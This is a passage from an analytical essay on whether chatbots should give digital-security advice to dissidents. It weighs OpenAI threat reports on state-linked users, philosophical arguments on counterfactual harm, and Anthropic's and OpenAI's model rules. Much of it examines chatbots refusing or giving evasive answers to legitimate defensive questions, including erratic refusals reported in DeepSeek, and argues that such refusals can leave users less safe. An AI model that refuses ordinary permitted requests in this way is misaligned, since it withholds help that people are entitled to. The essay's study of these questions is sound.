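| October 2025 | Plans and promotional material for a tool to scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content | OpenAI mentions no refusal | OpenAI could not confirm that any agency used the tool |
| October 2025 | A proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority | OpenAI mentions no refusal | OpenAI could not confirm that the system exists |
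| October 2025 | Who funded an X account critical of the government, and who organised a petition in Mongolia | Public information only, without the funders or organisers | Unknown |
| February 2026 | A plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Refused | The operation apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | Editing of status reports on operations against dissidents and other critics | Edited them | Public posts matched some of the operations described |
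| June 2026 | Insulting comments about Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li | Refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks | Most posts OpenAI found from the campaign got little or no response |
| June 2026 | A concept for a system to collect and analyse posts by "key persons" | About 500 words on storing and managing data, nothing on how to collect it | Unknown |

These users mostly asked ChatGPT for help with paperwork, such as proposals, promotional material and reports to superiors. None asked it to do the monitoring.

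The February case is the best evidence that a large service can manage without ChatGPT. The user asked for the plan against Takaichi in mid-October 2025 and stopped when the model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report to polish, and it broadly followed the rejected plan. Another report claimed that 300 people in the user's province worked on such operations, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams also used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mainly open-weight models on their own computers.

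The same case also counts against the argument, because a well-staffed service still found ChatGPT useful for its reports. A team of 300 has many reports to write, and saving time on them leaves more time for the work itself.

These claims come from the user's own reports, and someone writing for superiors has reason to exaggerate. OpenAI matched some of them to public posts, including a rare hashtag and a fake obituary for a living dissident. It couldn't check the claims about staff numbers or AI models.

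All three reports cover only accounts that OpenAI detected and chose to write about. OpenAI calls the October findings a "limited snapshot" and says they look like the work of individual users, not of institutions that had adopted ChatGPT. The reports can't show how many officers use chatbots, and they reveal little about rival chatbots or models that run on police computers. OpenAI also presents this work as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, which may influence the cases it selects.

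A more important gap is that OpenAI's reports would probably miss an officer who studied protesters' precautions by asking ordinary questions. OpenAI looks for abuse, and a question about securing a phone isn't abuse, so the officer would look like any other customer. So even though none of the users linked to Chinese government bodies is reported to have asked how to secure a phone, this is only weak evidence that state services have no use for the advice.

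### Officers who study the advice

Officials have read the security guides written for activists. In 2014 Ethiopia prosecuted members of the Zone 9 bloggers' group. According to EFF, prosecutors submitted the guide Security in a Box as evidence, along with guides to message encryption and secure passphrases. Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia* (2014) cites media reports that the authorities charged one blogger, Soliana Shimeles, in her absence with coordinating training based on Security in a Box. The guide's makers, Tactical Tech and Front Line Defenders, protested that anyone could find it on the internet.

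The terrorism case ended in acquittals in October 2015, according to Freedom Now's *Zone 9 Bloggers*. Amnesty International's *Fresh trial for two Zone-9 bloggers flies in the face of justice* (2017) reports that a court later found enough evidence to try two of the bloggers on other charges. The court counted their training in the Security in a Box guide against them, along with training in campaigning, leadership and monitoring demonstrations.

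Years before ChatGPT existed, the Ethiopian prosecutors used a public guide to present ordinary caution as a crime. They needed only a copy of the guide, which didn't enable them to read encrypted messages.

A chatbot gives such an official a quick summary in their own language and answers follow-up questions. This helps somewhat, mainly if the official would not have read a long guide. But the official can't see what the chatbot told a particular dissident. The official can learn the usual advice by asking a typical question several times, but not which parts she followed or what she said about her circumstances.

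She loses that advantage if the police obtain her conversation, which would help a prosecutor like those in the Zone 9 case much more than a saved copy of Security in a Box would.

### Local police

The claim about trained staff is weakest for small and poorly funded police forces. A district station may have one officer who is good with phones, or none. An officer there could ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar messaging app or summarise a post in another language. The station could gain much more than a national agency would, and perhaps more than a dissident who had already followed a guide.

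Nobody has published figures on this. The closest evidence comes from one group of accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report. Besides the monitoring concept, its users wanted assessments of the risks to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitioners, crowds in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. That looks more like the daily work of a city's police than of an elite intelligence unit, but OpenAI couldn't establish who employed the users. The other group probably worked for a private company whose clients included provincial governments, so some of the gain may go to contractors.

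Free guides already gave local officers a general explanation of how encrypted apps work. Chatbots are useful to activists because they add patient, specific explanations, and there is no reason to expect those explanations to be worse when an officer asks.

Police use of chatbots does less harm than the skills of a station's own staff would suggest, because the station can often call a state specialist in the provincial capital or send a seized phone there. The specialist may be busy, however, and keep such help for important cases. A dissident usually has nobody comparable to call.

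Local police also get much of their power from what no chatbot supplies. They can take a phone, search a flat and hold the owner until she gives them the password. An officer who can do that gains little from understanding the encryption. Knowledge helps police more when they have the phone but not the owner's cooperation, or when they would otherwise have overlooked something.

A chatbot can also refuse to explain how to get into someone else's phone while still explaining how to lock one's own. This separates the two uses fairly well when people say honestly what they want to do. It works less well when an officer poses as the owner, because a real owner who is locked out may ask the same question.

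### Translation and office work

Chatbots can translate, tailor their answers and respond at any hour. This helps activists, but it can also help a unit that monitors dissidents. Guides offered the unit none of these features, so any benefit it gets from them is new.

Translation is probably the most useful capability for units that watch exiles or ethnic minorities, since they may have few people who read those groups' languages. The October 2025 report describes operators whose activity looked like work for Chinese intelligence and whose targets included groups critical of the Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails in several languages and to fix their software. OpenAI found no new offensive abilities, only "incremental efficiency" in the form of fewer language mistakes and faster routine coding. Fewer language mistakes still make the emails more dangerous to recipients,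 because clumsy wording helps people recognise a false message.

Round-the-clock availability matters much less to such a unit than to an activist whose friend has just been arrested, because the unit can put staff on a night shift.

To get tailored help, the unit has to describe its work to the company that runs the chatbot. The officer in the February case revealed a great deal about secret operations while asking the chatbot to improve some writing, and OpenAI then published those details. A more careful unit would run an open-weight model on its own computers, as the officer's colleagues apparently did. A dissident is less likely to own hardware that can run a good model.

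These gains come from a chatbot's general ability to write, translate and program. If a company stopped its chatbot from answering questions about encryption, the gains would remain, but activists would lose the advice. The gains are therefore a reason to watch for abusive accounts and refuse some requests, but not to withhold security advice. They do count against chatbots when judging whether dissidents would be safer in a world without them.

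Companies can stop only part of this use. OpenAI places many of the requests it sees in a "gray zone", because a translation may be harmless or abusive depending on what the user does with it. If a chatbot refused to translate messages about a protest, it would inconvenience a monitoring unit that has its own models, but it might leave a foreign reporter or an exile's lawyer unable to read the messages.

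### Armed groups, criminals and abusers

Armed groups took security advice from activists long before chatbots. In November 2015, Wired and other outlets published what they described as an Islamic State security manual. Gizmodo's *There Is No 24/7 ISIS Help Desk* explains that Cyberkov, a Kuwaiti security company, had written it in July 2014 for journalists and activists in places such as Gaza. Wired corrected its article. BuzzFeed News' *The Secret ISIS Cyber Guide Was Actually Just An Arabic Guide* confirms the origin and quotes Cyberkov's chief executive, Abdullah AlAli, as saying the advice came partly from EFF.

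The headlines were therefore wrong about who wrote the manual, but supporters of Islamic State probably did share it. Aaron Brantly, a researcher at the US military academy at West Point, showed Gizmodo screenshots of accounts linking to the manual that he said were affiliated with the group. AlAli doubted this at first but later accepted that it was possible. MEMRI's *Pro-ISIS Twitter Account Posts EFF Secure Messaging Scorecard* records a similar case from that August, when an affiliated account recommended EFF's public ratings of messaging apps.

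Such groups also had people to ask for help. For the Combating Terrorism Center's *Extremist Forums Provide Digital OpSec Training*, Brantly and Muhammad al-Ubaydi examined more than 40 conversations on jihadist forums over about a year. Members with technical skills answered beginners' questions quickly, and some recommended tools that developers had made for human rights activists. The researchers noted that many of the answers were easy to find on non-profits' websites. They also collected 24 training manuals in Arabic.

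An organised armed group thus already had something like a guide and a helpline, and it still does. *Islamic State Information Technology* (Bolpagni, 2025) reports that an outlet supporting Islamic State resumed its own series of security advice in August 2025. A chatbot probably saves members of such a group some time but adds little else.

A chatbot could add more for a person who has no group, such as a lone attacker or a small-time criminal. That person can read a public guide but has to work out alone which parts apply. A chatbot removes some of that difficulty, as it does for an activist. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, BuzzFeed News reported that a phone found near the scene held a record of the attackers' calls and texts on open channels. Good advice was freely available at the time, including in Arabic. If chatbots make people more likely to follow such advice, some of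 those people will be criminals whose carelessness used to help the police.

An abuser's case is different because he often wants to get into someone else's phone. Guides such as Surveillance Self-Defense don't teach that, so a chatbot that explained it would give him something new and dangerous. One user in Kim and colleagues' sample asked how to secretly gather information about a contact, such as when they were online. Companies have good reason to refuse requests like this, and dissidents lose very little when they do. An abuser who wants to hide his own messages from the police is harder to deal with, because his question may be identical to a journalist's.

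So these users do gain something, and no company can give defensive advice to every dissident without also giving it to some of these users. Publishing such advice has long carried this risk. Chatbots increase it most when these users are isolated, and isolated activists are also the ones chatbots help most.

### Guides, helplines and chatbots

Guide publishers accept this drawback and let anyone read the advice, partly because an activist who had to identify herself first might never read it.

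Access Now, by contrast, vets its new clients. Its *Helpline Mandate* lets staff turn away people outside civil society, people under 18, current holders of political office, and anyone affiliated with criminal, military or violent groups. Staff use a template, *First reply*, to ask new clients what they do, whether they can link to their work, and who can vouch for them. They then give the client's name, email address and organisation to trusted contacts, but not the reason for the request.

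Vetting is meant to keep out people who want access to someone else's account, not to keep security advice away from the police. Access Now's *Computer Security Events and Incidents Definition* gives further reasons for it. Adversaries might trick staff into releasing information, use a request to get into the helpline's systems, or invent incidents to use up its capacity. Helping a disreputable organisation could also damage Access Now's reputation.

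Most of these dangers arise because a helpline has limited staff, confidential files and contacts at technology companies. A chatbot that only gives advice has no case files on other activists to release and can't persuade a social media company to hand over an account. A false request to it also doesn't delay anyone else's answer. The argument for vetting would be much stronger for an AI system that could release such files or get an account handed over.

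| | Guide | Vetted helpline | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone who can open or print it | Adults in civil society who pass the checks | Anyone the company hasn't blocked or banned |
| What a dissident has to reveal | Almost nothing | Who she is, what she does and what has gone wrong | The details she wants the advice to fit |
| What an officer can get | The same text as everyone else | Nothing if the checks work, and possibly someone's account if they fail | Answers to the officer's own questions |
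| What the provider can do about misuse | Very little | Decline the case or stop helping | Refuse a request or ban the account, if it notices |

Vetting also excludes people who need help. A 17-year-old protester is too young for Access Now's helpline, and someone new to activism may know nobody who can vouch for her. People can ask the helpline to skip vetting, according to Access Now's *First response, Email to Client*, but staff still have to decide what they can safely do for a stranger.

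If chatbot companies vetted people who asked about security, they would have to collect dissidents' names and somehow judge who deserved help. A list of those names would be valuable to the states that pursue dissidents. Vetting might also favour police over dissidents. A police officer can show a genuine identity document or, with some effort, a convincing false one, but the North Korean defectors in China had no documents they could safely show.

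Companies already use a crude filter that blocks users by country, but both groups of accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report got around it with VPNs. A dissident in China can try a VPN too, but she may not be able to pay for a reliable one, and the police may hold its use against her. An officer doing approved work has less to fear. The filter therefore probably keeps out more dissidents than officers.

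Banning accounts for what their users do is better targeted. It leaves the advice open to strangers and removes people who reveal that they are harassing or monitoring others. It misses those who reveal nothing, and banned users can open new accounts, but dissidents don't have to prove who they are.

### An example with a dissident, a police unit and an agency

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country has 1,000 dissidents. The local police pursue 900 of them and a national agency pursues the other 100. A dissident counts as exposed if the authorities learn the names of her contacts within a year.

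Without a chatbot, the dissidents have a guide that most of them have only half read. The local police have one officer who searches the web and sometimes gets help from the provincial capital, while the agency has trained specialists and its own AI models. With these resources alone, the police expose 30% of the people they pursue and the agency exposes 80%.

| Who uses the chatbot | Exposed by local police | Exposed by the agency | Total |
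|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Only dissidents | 135 | 76 | 211 |
| Dissidents, police and agency | 180 | 77 | 257 |
| Only police and agency | 315 | 81 | 396 |

If only the dissidents use the chatbot, 139 fewer of them are exposed. If the authorities use it too, the local police expose 45 more people and the agency exposes one more, so the argument that state services gain nothing is nearly right about the agency but wrong about the police. Dissidents lose a third of their gain, though 93 fewer of them are still exposed than without chatbots.

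The outcome depends mainly on how much the local police gain. The police would have to expose 138 more people, about three times the 45 in the table, to cancel the dissidents' benefit. Nobody has measured either number in a real country.

The last row represents a country where the company blocks access, officials have VPNs and dissidents don't. In that case, 46 more dissidents are exposed than if chatbots didn't exist. A company that worries about helping the police can therefore make matters worse if its restrictions mostly stop dissidents.

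The gain also depends on who is doing the pursuing. If the agency pursued 600 of the 1,000 and every rate stayed the same, 600 people would be exposed without chatbots and 542 if everyone used them. The gain would fall from 93 to 58, because better advice does little against an adversary that usually succeeds anyway.

The example leaves out the people an armed group or an abuser might harm. The chatbot might also help a lone attacker whom the police would otherwise have caught. One killing could outweigh many of the 93 exposures avoided, so even a small chance of one matters. But only the increase in that chance counts against the chatbot, and there is no increase if the attacker would have followed a public guide just as well.

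## Whether a free guide makes refusal harmless

An organiser asks a chatbot how to prepare her phone in case the police arrest her, and the chatbot declines. The company that runs it could say she has lost very little, because EFF publishes the same advice for free. The company could also use the free guide to defend answering, by saying that the state gains very little if the person asking turns out to be a police officer.

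Both defences start from the fact that the advice is public:

- Anyone can read a free guide. A dissident can go there after a refusal, so refusing costs her little.
- Anyone can read a free guide. An officer could have learned the same things there, so answering gives the state little.

If publication alone supported both conclusions, it would hardly matter whether the chatbot answered. A refusal would be harmless, but it would also be pointless, because the officer could read the guide too. A company that refuses in order to keep advice from the police therefore has to explain why the guide is a good substitute for dissidents but a poor one for officers.

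### What each argument has to assume

That explanation has to lie in differences between people, because the guide is the same for everyone. The arguments for refusing and for answering depend on different assumptions, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that this dissident would find the guide, understand it and follow it correctly, and the second is that this officer would have learned the same things anyway, from the guide or a colleague.

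| | The officer would have learned it anyway | The officer would not have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| **The dissident would have used the guide well** | Answering and refusing have much the same result | Refusing costs her little and keeps something from the officer |
| **The dissident would not have used the guide well** | Refusing costs her a lot and protects nobody | Refusing costs her a lot and keeps something from the officer |

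Refusing is clearly better only when a well-trained activist faces a poorly trained police station. Answering is clearly better when a protester who has never heard of EFF faces a national agency with its own specialists. If that protester faces the poorly trained police station instead, refusing withholds help from both, and someone has to weigh her loss against the officer's. The chatbot usually can't tell which case applies, because users don't have to give their names or describe their training.

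The shared premise that the advice is already public is also only partly true. Free guides give general advice, which may not include an answer tailored to one person's situation. This organiser can't learn from a guide that her old tablet is still logged in to the group chat. Advice that is public in English may also not exist in Persian.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers have long studied a similar excuse. An engineer might defend a job designing weapons by saying that somebody else would otherwise take it. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Glover (1975) observes that most people don't take this excuse very seriously. But anyone who thinks that only the consequences of a decision matter will find it hard to reject, because refusing the job seems to achieve nothing if the weapons will exist either way.

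In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit eats one villager's beans. In a second raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as after the first raid.

Glover answers the bandit example with a principle of divisibility, which holds that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm. The principle doesn't apply where nothing happens until the total reaches a certain level. In an election, for example, an extra vote for a candidate who loses by thousands doesn't change who wins.

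Digital security has both kinds of case. Suppose the police seize ten phones, each holding a group's member list. If two have no passcode, helping another member lock hers doesn't protect the list. The time officers save adds up, more like the beans. An answer that saves an officer two minutes may not expose anybody in particular, but 10,000 such answers save more than 300 hours of police work.

Glover also worried that if people learned that "it makes no difference" is sometimes a good excuse, they would use it to justify terrible behaviour. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the solution was to keep the idea among a few people with specialised knowledge. A chatbot company that publishes its rules can't do that. If one company may refuse because a guide exists, every other company may do the same.

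Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, shows how easily people miscount what they have contributed. Four people can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to take the place of any of them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people. Going elsewhere saves ten more people in total, because the fifth person will take your place and the miners will be saved either way. You would miss this if you claimed a quarter of the miners as your share, since joining would then seem to save 25 lives and going elsewhere only ten.

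A chatbot company overstates its effect if it takes credit for every protester it advised, including those whom a guide would have helped equally well. The same reasoning can justify leaving someone to use a guide, but only if the guide would in fact help them. In Derek Parfit's example of trapped miners, you can leave the rescue because another person will take your place as soon as you go. A guide doesn't step in like this, because it helps only people who go and find it.

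Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances and small effects when many people are involved. Suppose a refusal raises each person's chance of being exposed by only one in 10,000. If a million people are refused, about 100 will be exposed who would otherwise have been safe, even though it was true for each of them that the guide made the risk tiny.

In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference alone. Parfit answers by looking at the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the harm by acting differently. Suppose ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refuse a Persian speaker's question, and each company says its refusal made no difference because the other two also refused. If any one answer would have helped her, each company could have prevented the harm by itself, so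 the excuse is false. The excuse is stronger if she needed all three answers, for example because people in her group use different chatbots and one unprepared member would put everyone at risk. Even then, the three companies have together made the group unsafe.

Fairness may matter as well as consequences. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes an objection to Glover that unfairness is bad even when it burdens no one. Suppose a chatbot answers a protester in Chile but refuses the same question from a protester in Cambodia, and the Cambodian then finds an equally good guide in Khmer. She is no less safe than the Chilean, but she could still fairly complain that the company treated her worse.

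### Harm or a failure to benefit

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. A company might therefore accept that a refusal leaves the organiser less safe but deny that it harmed her.

Whether a free guide makes refusal harmless depends partly on what harm is. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, sets out the influential counterfactual comparative account: an event harms a person overall if she is worse off than she would have been without it. Marginal value uses the same comparison. On this account, a refusal harms her if the chatbot would otherwise have given her a good answer and she would have been safer with it, but not if the guide protected her just as well.

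The definition has two well-known problems that bear on chatbots. One is that it counts some failures to benefit people as harm. If Batman buys golf clubs and decides not to give them to Robin, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. A company could compare its chatbot's refusal to Batman's decision.

The other is the preemption problem. A thief steals Robin's clubs a minute before a second thief would have. Robin would have lost them anyway, so on this definition the first thief didn't harm him, which seems wrong. Similarly, a chatbot might show an officer where to find copies of an activist's deleted messages an hour before the officer would have learned this from a guide. The definition implies that the answer didn't harm her, even though it helped the police find her messages.

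Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, compares the outcome of what someone did with what would have happened if they had done nothing. A plain refusal is close to doing nothing, so it would rarely count as a harm. An evasive answer that leaves out cloud backups could count as one, because the person might have kept looking if they had received no answer.

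Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that only some of the available alternatives are relevant, depending on the question a situation raises. In the organiser's case, the question might be how the company should have handled her message, or whether it should have offered her a chatbot at all. Whether the refusal looks harmful could depend on which question is asked.

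The preemption problem matters more for assigning blame than for choosing a rule. If the officer was about to read the guide, refusing would not have protected the activist, however harm is defined. So a company can still compare the outcomes of answering and refusing when it decides what its chatbot should do. But it shouldn't conclude that it has no responsibility just because somebody else would have done the same thing.

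The comparison with Batman is weaker when people have come to depend on a service. If Robin had already paid for the clubs, a shop assistant who kept them would clearly be wronging him. A free user hasn't paid, but she may have made plans that depend on the service. Parents on a beach watch their children less closely when there is a lifeguard, so a lifeguard who doesn't help a struggling child can't excuse himself by saying that a passer-by might have done the same.

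Suppose the organiser never read a guide because the chatbot had always answered her questions, and then it refuses the night before the march. She is now worse off than if the chatbot had never existed, which most people would call a harm. The same is true when a government blocks a chatbot that people have started to rely on. A company can reduce such harms by making refusals predictable, so that people know in advance when they need another source. Erratic refusals, like those Gazzetta found when it tested DeepSeek, are worse in this respect than a strict rule that users know about.

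A chatbot can also refuse after the organiser has typed in her plans, her weaknesses and perhaps her friends' names to get tailored advice. The company then has this information, but she has no advice. Even if the guide gives her exactly what the chatbot would have, she would have been safer reading it from the start.

The distinction between harming and failing to help should probably matter less for a large service than it does between two people. Individuals need some freedom not to help, partly because they would otherwise have no time or money left for their own lives. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot company here, because its model is already running and an answer costs little more than a refusal. Its staff are also choosing a rule for everyone who asks, and some of those people will be less safe whether the rule is to answer or to refuse. The distinction still matters for mistakes.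 If someone is arrested after following a chatbot's false instructions, the company bears more responsibility than if the chatbot had told her plainly that it couldn't help.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, lists eight considerations for deciding how much weight to give a possible harm. One is counterfactual impact, illustrated by a request for freely available information. This consideration favors answering, because Claude should worry less about providing information that a malicious user could easily find elsewhere.

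Anthropic tells Claude to give less weight to the harms of an answer when the information is available elsewhere, but it doesn't tell Claude to discount the benefits to well-meaning users for the same reason. It also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and it counts failing to provide useful information as a downside. Public availability is therefore a reason for Claude to answer rather than refuse.

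The same guide is available to people who intend harm and to people who are mildly worried about their phones, but it may be reasonable to assume that the first group will search harder for it. This assumption is less convincing for a small-time criminal, who may be as careless as anyone else.

Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to choose the best response to all of them. Its example is asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude can answer because most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and answering gives the few with bad intentions little extra help. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse them. Claude can help with others even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small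 or the benefit to the remaining users is large.

A question about keeping the police out of one's own phone would probably pass this test. The 1,000 people sending it might include activists, journalists, people with private photos, some criminals and one or two police officers. To work out how much harm a refusal would do, one has to consider their intentions and also estimate how many would read a guide instead, how many would ask a friend who is misinformed about Telegram, and how many would give up.

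Anthropic doesn't treat public availability as decisive. If a user asks for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, it wants Claude to hesitate even if the user could get them elsewhere, because providing them readily would not fit Claude's character. This reason doesn't depend on consequences. Glover discusses a similar idea from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can still refuse to take part in them.

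The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule that comes close to the counterfactual argument. Models may translate, summarise or reformat material a user has pasted in, even if they would not be allowed to write it themselves. OpenAI reasons that changing the form of something the user already has adds very little risk.

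However, the user has to supply the material itself, not just a link or a title. OpenAI thus distinguishes between what a person has and what she could in principle get. Arguments that rely on information already being public tend to blur this difference. EFF's page is equally public for an activist who has it open and one who has never heard of EFF, but only the first has the advice.

Elsewhere, OpenAI bars its models from providing private information about people even if it is already online. This rule protects dissidents, since police who want an activist's home address might otherwise argue that it was already on the web. Collecting scattered facts in one place can cause harm even if each fact was public.

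A user's stated purpose can also justify refusing to give information that is publicly available. If someone says they want to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that they can buy enough explosives, the model should refuse, even though the formula is in any school geometry book. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The model should answer if someone asks for the volume of such a bomb without suggesting that they mean to build one.

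When a user's purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and help. The model should never ask people their purpose to decide whether to refuse. This suits dissidents, because answering truthfully could endanger them, while an officer could easily make up a purpose.

The hard cases are in countries where protecting oneself is illegal. OpenAI tells its models not to give detailed steps for illicit activities. In Iran, owning a Starlink terminal can get someone arrested, and a model that followed Iranian law would have to withhold advice that it could give in Canada. But OpenAI also says that its models must never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that ChatGPT's users should have easy access to trustworthy information critical to their safety. These principles support giving the advice in Iran too.

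OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates to its rules in December 2025 and August 2026. These mainly concern teenagers, false premises and explaining a model's limits, and the notes mention no changes to the rules discussed here. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so someone who has read the rules still can't be sure of getting an answer.

### When a referral is enough

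A chatbot that declines can still tell the user where to go. This may seem to solve the problem, since the guide's authors have checked their advice and the chatbot's answer is unchecked. For some questions it does. But a referral replaces an answer only if several conditions hold:

- The guide or helpline deals with the user's actual problem, in a language she reads.
- She can reach it from where she is, and opening it won't put her in danger.
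- It is still running and up to date, and she meets its conditions for getting help.
- She has enough time to use it.
- The chatbot has made clear that it isn't answering, so she doesn't mistake a vague reply for complete advice.

These conditions fail most often for people with few alternatives.

| Person and problem | Referral | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A student who reads English wants to learn threat modelling before next term | EFF's security plan | Usually, because she has time and the method changes slowly |
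| A journalist has received a spyware warning from Apple | Access Now's helpline | Not quite: she needs the specialist, but also an immediate warning not to wipe the phone |
| A Persian speaker wants to lock her phone before a march | EFF's guide or Access Now's helpline | No, because neither covers Persian |
| A 17-year-old protester has lost an account | Access Now's helpline | Perhaps not, because staff can turn away people under 18 |
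| An activist wants to know whether her old tablet still has her deleted chats | A guide to her messaging app | Only if the guide covers that combination of devices |
| A friend of an arrested organiser needs help tonight, during mass protests | A helpline | Not alone, because the helpline may be full |

A referral to a particular page is better than one to an organisation's home page. It is better still if the chatbot can open the page, which also confirms that the organisation still exists, and point out the relevant passage. But a chatbot that does this is already giving most of the answer.

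The developers' rules account for some of this. Anthropic wants Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, even when a business using Claude in its product has restricted the topics Claude can discuss. It also wants Claude to refer people to emergency services or give them basic safety information when their lives are at risk. For a dissident, emergency services may include the police she is hiding from, so the safety information is a much better choice.

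OpenAI treats some bare referrals as failures. In one of its examples, a user on a video call asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. A model that only recommends professional guidance breaks the rules, because it should mention the loose grip it can see on the knife. But when a user asks how to start using a chainsaw, OpenAI accepts a response that recommends professional guidance, because a beginner could be badly hurt. By the same reasoning, a bare referral is easier to justify when someone asks how to preserve evidence of spyware than when they ask how to set a longer passcode.

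It is unclear how many people would follow a referral. The nearest evidence is a study of web searches by the Pew Research Center (2025), *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source in Google's AI-written summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Far more than 1% would probably follow a referral after a refusal, because people who got no answer have more reason to click than people who have already read a summary. But it would be unwise to assume that nearly everyone would.

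For most defensive questions, a chatbot helps more by both answering and referring the user elsewhere than by doing only one. The user gets something she can do now and a checked source to compare it with. A referral alone makes most sense when a wrong step would be hard to undo and a specialist is available in time. Even then, the chatbot can tell her what not to touch while she waits.

### What chatbots may do to the guides

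Someone has to pay for the guide and keep it up to date, and chatbots could make that harder. The argument for refusing assumes the guide will always be available.

Chatbots depend on the guides for much of what they can tell activists. Developers train models on web pages, and a chatbot with web search may read EFF's current page before it answers. JESS is designed to draw partly on published guides. If the guides went out of date, so would some of the chatbots' answers, and users would have fewer good pages to check the answers against.

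A chatbot can weaken a source it learned from. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the quality of posts didn't change significantly, so ChatGPT was not replacing only simple or repetitive questions.

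Stack Overflow is a closer analogy for Reddit than for EFF. Visitors write the content on both Stack Overflow and Reddit, so when fewer people visit, less gets written. EFF pays staff to write its guides, and they can continue even if fewer people read them. EFF's staff were still writing and updating guides in 2025, the third year after ChatGPT's release.

Fewer readers could still hurt the guides indirectly. Foundations often ask how many people a project reaches, some readers become donors, and others report mistakes. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human visits to Wikipedia, which also relies on donations, had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the drop partly to AI and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. However, the recent funding cuts are a more immediate danger than chatbots to the groups that help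 activists.

Chatbots also send people to websites. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that ChatGPT referred more than 25 million visits to news sites between January and May 2025, compared with just under a million in the same period of 2024. But news sites' search traffic had fallen by more than 600 million visits from its mid-2024 peak. The ChatGPT referrals made up for only a small part of that loss, and AI may not have caused all of it.

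Guides may fare better than news sites when people turn to chatbots. Many people who need EFF's guide have never heard of it, so a chatbot that names it may bring readers who would otherwise have asked a phone repairer. EFF also depends less on visits than a newspaper with advertisements does, because it wants people to be safer, and a chatbot that passes on its advice correctly serves that goal even if nobody opens the page. This is hard to prove to a foundation, which can count visits but can't see what people learned from a chatbot.

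The earlier example of 1,000 protesters, which uses invented numbers, shows how a weaker guide would change the calculation. Benefits minus harms came to 400 with a chatbot, 200 more than with the guide alone. Suppose the guide then loses its funding and goes out of date, and the chatbot's answers get worse too. If 400 people now act correctly and 160 end up worse off, benefits minus harms fall to 240, only 40 more than with the original guide alone.

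Someone who measured the chatbot's value at that point could easily miss the decline. If the outdated guide alone would protect only 100 people, the chatbot appears to add 140, not 40. A refusal also does more damage than before, because the page the chatbot refers people to now protects half as many.

Refusing more questions might send the guides some extra readers, but it would be a poor way to protect them because people who don't follow the referral would be left with nothing. AI companies could instead link to the relevant page whenever their chatbots rely on it, share figures on how often this happens, and help pay for updates and translations. A Persian edition of Surveillance Self-Defense, for example, would give chatbots a checked text to draw on and Iranians a guide to save before the next internet blackout.
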